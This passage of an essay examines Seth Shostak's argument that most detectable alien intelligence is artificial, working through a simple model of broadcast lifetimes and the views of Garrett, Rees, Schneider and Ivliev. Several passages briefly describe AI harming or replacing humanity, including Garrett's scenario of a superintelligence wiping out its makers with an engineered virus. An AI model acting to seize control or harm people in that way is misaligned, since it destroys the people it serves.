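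The goldfish argument addresses only malice. Many goldfish die because their owners forget to feed them, and people have wiped out wild species they had nothing against. A machine could likewise harm people while doing something else. The competition Shostak describes adds to this risk, because if fear of a rival pushes people to put a machine in charge, it also pushes them to do so before they know whether it is safe.

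He has said little else in print about the dangers of human-built AI, and no statement from him about regulating or slowing it has surfaced. Other people's alarm sometimes appears alongside his forecasts. Green suggested that smart machines might leave humans "enslaved or killed". The Big Picture Science blurb for the Singularity Summit episode includes the question of whether we can stop machines from turning us into "protoplasmic peons", but this is advertising copy for a show whose guests included Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

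Shostak has said more about alien machines. Spalding quotes him as writing that hostile ones would probably be impossible to keep at bay, and as telling Popular Mechanics that they probably couldn't be bothered to come and destroy our cities, given the effort and expense. This reassurance doesn't apply to machines built on Earth, because they would already be here.

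## What the forecast contributes to the claim that aliens are machines

Shostak took his case for machine aliens to the International Astronautical Congress in Daejeon, South Korea, in October 2009. In the abstract of his talk, *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he wrote that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents the technology for communication. Searches of habitable planets may therefore be "chasing a very short-lived prey". The journal *Acta Astronautica* put the full paper online the following July, according to Edwards (2010), in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*. In his 2017 editorial, Shostak spelled out a condition, that "something similar happens to other technological societies". Put together, his timescale argument runs as follows:

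1. We can detect a species only if it has radio or lasers.
2. A species with radio or lasers builds thinking machines within a few centuries.
3. The machines last far longer than a few centuries.
4. Therefore, most of the intelligence we could detect is artificial.

The step to the conclusion relies on a general fact about sampling, which Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, worked out for SETI. If civilizations start at arbitrary times, the chance of catching one is proportional to how long it lasts. They compare this to an old-growth forest, where perhaps 1% of all the trees that ever live reach 1,000 years, but 10% of the trees standing on any given day are that old. On their simplest assumption about lifetimes, the intelligences we detect will last twice as long, on average, as intelligences in general. (Frank is the same astrophysicist who doubts that AI can think.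 The statistics work for anything long-lived, whether or not it is a machine.)

### Why the date hardly matters

A simple model shows how much each premise contributes. Suppose that species take up radio at a steady rate. They broadcast for an average of b years as biological species, and a fraction p of them build machines that go on broadcasting for m years. At any moment, the biological share of all senders is:

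`b / (b + p × m)`

In 2016, Shostak forecast human-level AI between 2100 and 2250. If the biological stage began with radio in 1900, it would last 200 to 350 years. He has given no length for the machine stage, saying only that machines have "no obvious limits to the length of their existence" (quoted in *Looking for E.T.?*). The table mostly uses a million years for that stage.

| Species that build machines | Biological stage | Machine stage | Species without machines | Biological share of senders |
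|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 years | 1 million years | None | 0.02% |
| All | 350 years | 1 million years | None | 0.035% |
| All | 10,000 years | 1 million years | None | 1% |
| All | 200 years | 100 years | None | 67% |
| All | 350 years | 100 years | None | 78% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 years | 1 million years | Broadcast for 200 years | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 years | 1 million years | Broadcast for a million years | 90% |
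| 1 in 5,000 | 200 years | 1 million years | Broadcast for 200 years | 50% |

The first two rows show why Shostak could say that the date doesn't matter. An error of 150 years in the forecast changes the result by less than 0.02 percentage points. Even if thinking machines took 10,000 years to arrive, 99% of senders would still be artificial.

The other premises matter far more. If machines last only a century, most senders are biological under either of Shostak's dates. If few species build lasting machines, the share of senders that are machines depends on how long the other species keep transmitting. Suppose one species in ten builds lasting machines. If the other nine fall silent after 200 years, machines still make up 99.8% of senders, but if those nine find some other way to last a million years, only 10% of senders are machines.

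The argument depends on how long machines last and how many species build them, and a forecast about Earth can't settle either question. If humans built human-level AI in 2030, that would confirm the second premise for one species, but we still wouldn't know whether the machines would be running in the year 3000 or whether any other species had built them.

The last row of the table gives the break-even point, at which one species in 5,000 builds lasting machines. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, give a reason to think long-lived senders could be even rarer. A transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs, so they expect long broadcasts to be less common than short ones. They assume the number of signals lasting L years falls as L to the power −a. When a is above about 2, the first signal we detect is likely to be a young, short-lived one. With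 a at 3 and a minimum lifetime of one year, that signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years.

Their threshold matches the break-even point in the table. When a is 2, about one in 5,000 of the signals that last 200 years will last a million years, and when a is 3, only one in 25 million will. Nobody knows the real value of a, and thinking machines might have access to so much energy that a transmitter would use a trivial share of it.

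### Would the machines last?

Martin Rees, Britain's 15th Astronomer Royal, agrees with Shostak and expects an even longer machine stage. In an article for The Conversation, he wrote that organic civilizations would last "millennia at most" and their electronic descendants billions of years. He and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that we would be very unlikely to detect aliens during the "brief sliver of time" when they were still organic. If the machine stage lasts a billion years, the biological share in the first row falls by another factor of 1,000.

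The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar case in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020). She points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. An AI can also keep copies of itself in several places and survive conditions that would kill an animal. Copying supports a long machine stage better than speed does, because being faster doesn't make a machine last longer. Copies protect against accidents, but they wouldn't help against a fault they all share or a war between machines.

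This agreement among well-known researchers adds less support than it might seem to. Rees and the physicist Paul Davies chaired the 2015 symposium whose papers Shostak introduced in his 2017 editorial, and Schneider lists Shostak, Rees, Davies and Steven Dick as sharing her view. They are all extrapolating from the same technology on Earth, and none of them has observed how a machine civilization develops over the long term.

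Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, doubts that the machines would get the chance. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he proposed that AI ends most technical civilizations within 100 to 200 years, before they have settled other planets. A great filter is a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilization. Garrett estimated the number of broadcasting civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which they appear by how long each one broadcasts. Under optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, one appears in the galaxy every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two are broadcasting at any time.

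Garrett describes two ways this could happen, with opposite consequences for Shostak's claim. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, and a nuclear war destroys both people and machines. In the other, a superintelligence wipes out its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. That would end the biological stage early and leave a machine civilization, which is close to what Shostak expects. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this objection, asking what becomes of the machines that replace a biological civilization. Garrett accepts that such machines would be well suited to space travel, but takes the lack of any sign of them as evidence that very few survive. In the simple model, biological senders are the majority only if fewer than one species in 5,000 leaves machines that last a million years.

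It also matters whether a culture spreads out before it builds AI. In his Cosmic Questions essay, Shostak expected many advanced cultures to spread out first, survive because of it, and then have time to engineer synthetic intelligence. His later forecasts leave only a few centuries between radio and AI, which isn't long to settle other planets. Garrett worries that AI will arrive while a civilization still lives on one planet.

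### Would we still be able to see them?

Garrett's later work presents a problem for Shostak even if the machines survive. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argued that the lifetime of a civilization matters less than the time its technology stays within reach of our instruments. He gave a shorter version of the model in *SETI's blind spot* (2026). A civilization becomes visible when its technology reaches some minimum level, K_min. It disappears again when its technology passes K_max, beyond which it relies on physics or methods we wouldn't recognize. If technology grows exponentially, his formula amounts to:

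`visible time = doubling time × log2(K_max / K_min)`

Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min, which takes about 20 doublings. A civilization whose technology doubles every 25 years is then visible for about 500 years. If its technology doubles every five years, it is visible for about 100 years, and if it doubles every year, for only about 20. The choice of a million makes little difference, since even a ratio of a trillion would only double these times.

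On this model, Shostak's forecasts of rapid self-improvement weaken his argument that aliens are machines. His forecast of a five-year climb to the intelligence of all humanity requires technology to double every 1.8 months, and at that rate the machines would be visible for only three years. They would be visible for 18 years if the climb took 30 years, and for 30 years if technology doubled every 18 months, his usual figure for computer speed. If the biological stage lasted 200 years, between 87% and 99% of visible senders would be biological in these three cases.

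The biological stage might also be shorter than 200 years. Garrett points out that a small number of powerful analog broadcasters dominated Earth's radio output only from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, people have switched to huge numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over many frequencies. Even if the biological stage lasts only 60 years, biological senders are still the majority at all three machine growth rates.

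Garrett's model assumes that advanced technology disappears from view, which is doubtful. Growth can't continue at these rates for a million years, because a civilization would run into limits on energy and heat. Once growth stopped, its technology could stay at one level indefinitely, and nobody knows whether we could detect it. Garrett also expects some signs to last much longer than his formula suggests, such as beacons built to run for thousands of years and waste heat from huge structures. His model therefore gives us more reason to doubt that we will pick up ordinary radio traffic from machines than to doubt that we could find them at all.

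Automatic beacons also complicate Shostak's conclusion. Balbi and Ćirković (2021) observed in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* that how long a sign of technology lasts has almost nothing to do with the age of the civilization that made it. Biological aliens could build a transmitter that had no intelligence but kept running after they died out. It would have the same advantage in a search as a long-lived thinking machine.

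### One species as evidence

Shostak points to humans to explain why other species would build thinking machines. He qualified his 2010 forecast in BBC News' *Alien hunters 'should look for artificial intelligence'* with "at least if we're any example". In March 2026, according to Cosmic Log, he still guessed that aliens are machines, "because that's what we're doing, right?" Schneider likewise calls the human experience "the only example we have". That example is also unfinished because, as Kipping and colleagues note, the time human technology has lasted so far sets only a minimum for how long it will last.

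Shostak treats an AI future as a given. Caleb Scharf, one of Kipping's co-authors, considered a machine era only one possible path, for humans or anyone else. He did wonder, when talking to Jaime Green, whether biological intelligence is "a fleeting thing", and he thought it made sense to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years. Green was also skeptical in the excerpt that The Daily Beast published, partly because people who predict an AI future make it sound inevitable.

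Shostak doesn't need every species to build intelligent machines. In the simple model, one species in ten is enough for most signals to come from machines if the rest soon fall silent, so he could be right about most signals even if Scharf is right about inevitability. Green's doubts weaken Shostak's claim more if the species that choose not to build their successors are also the ones that last. This is plausible, since a society able to hold back from a dangerous technology might be good at surviving in general. Shostak would probably reply that rivalry makes holding back unlikely, but the evidence for that also comes only from humans.

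### Spreading through the galaxy

In the Cosmic Questions essay, Shostak added that machines can travel slowly between stars because they don't die of old age on the way, which makes rarity matter much less. At 1% of the speed of light, he wrote, they could spread through the galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, while the galaxy is about ten billion years old. By 2010 he thought the first machines to appear might dominate the galaxy's intelligence, a scenario he called "winner take all."

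A single family of machines with a million transmitters would count a million times in the model and could outnumber every biological sender in the galaxy. The claim about aliens would then depend heavily on whether that one family chose to transmit.

The same premise leads to the Fermi paradox: if an old civilization could have filled the galaxy so easily, why do we see no sign of one? In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly half a day's output from a large nuclear reactor. He expects that once AI could run mines and factories in space, some civilization would send out probes as backups of its knowledge and perhaps its biology. Since we have found no such probes, he concludes that probably no old, stable civilization with that ability has ever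 existed within reach of us. Ivliev is an independent researcher in Vienna with a doctorate in mathematical economics, according to *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026).

Rees and Livio disagree that expansion is likely. They suggest that machines free of natural selection needn't be aggressive or expansionist, and might spend a billion years leading "quiet, contemplative lives". Ivliev answers that every civilization would have to make the same choice, while a single exception could seed a large region. He also offers a formula in which backups are worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe times the value of survival exceeds the share of an energy budget they use. But he doesn't give the value of survival in a comparable unit, so the formula only illustrates his reasoning.

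The failure to find probes is weak evidence so far. Ivliev himself calls searches for alien artifacts underdeveloped, and a dead 10-kilogram object on an asteroid would be very hard to notice. Astronomers have looked harder for civilizations that use a whole galaxy's energy, and an infrared survey found no obvious case. Even if Ivliev is right, he hasn't refuted the timescale argument, because it concerns what share of detectable aliens are machines, and that share could be close to 100% even if no aliens are within our reach.

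### Where to search

If the aliens are machines, they need energy and raw materials but not water or air, so Shostak wants SETI to look beyond habitable planets. He has suggested hot young stars, black holes, neutron stars and the centers of galaxies, where energy is plentiful. He has also suggested Bok globules, dense clouds of dust at about −263 °C, because machines run more efficiently when they can shed heat into cold surroundings. Since the list includes both energy-rich places and very cold ones, assuming that aliens are machines doesn't narrow the search much. In the talk that *Electronic E.T* covers, he proposed watching the lines of sight between two energy-rich places, in case machines at one are signaling to machines at the other. Garrett would add broadband radio searches and surveys for waste heat, and Ivliev would inspect the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in our own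 solar system. Shostak wants his colleagues to keep searching Earth-like planets, but he told BBC News that the new targets deserve "at least a few percent of our time", which would be reasonable even if the timescale argument is probably wrong.
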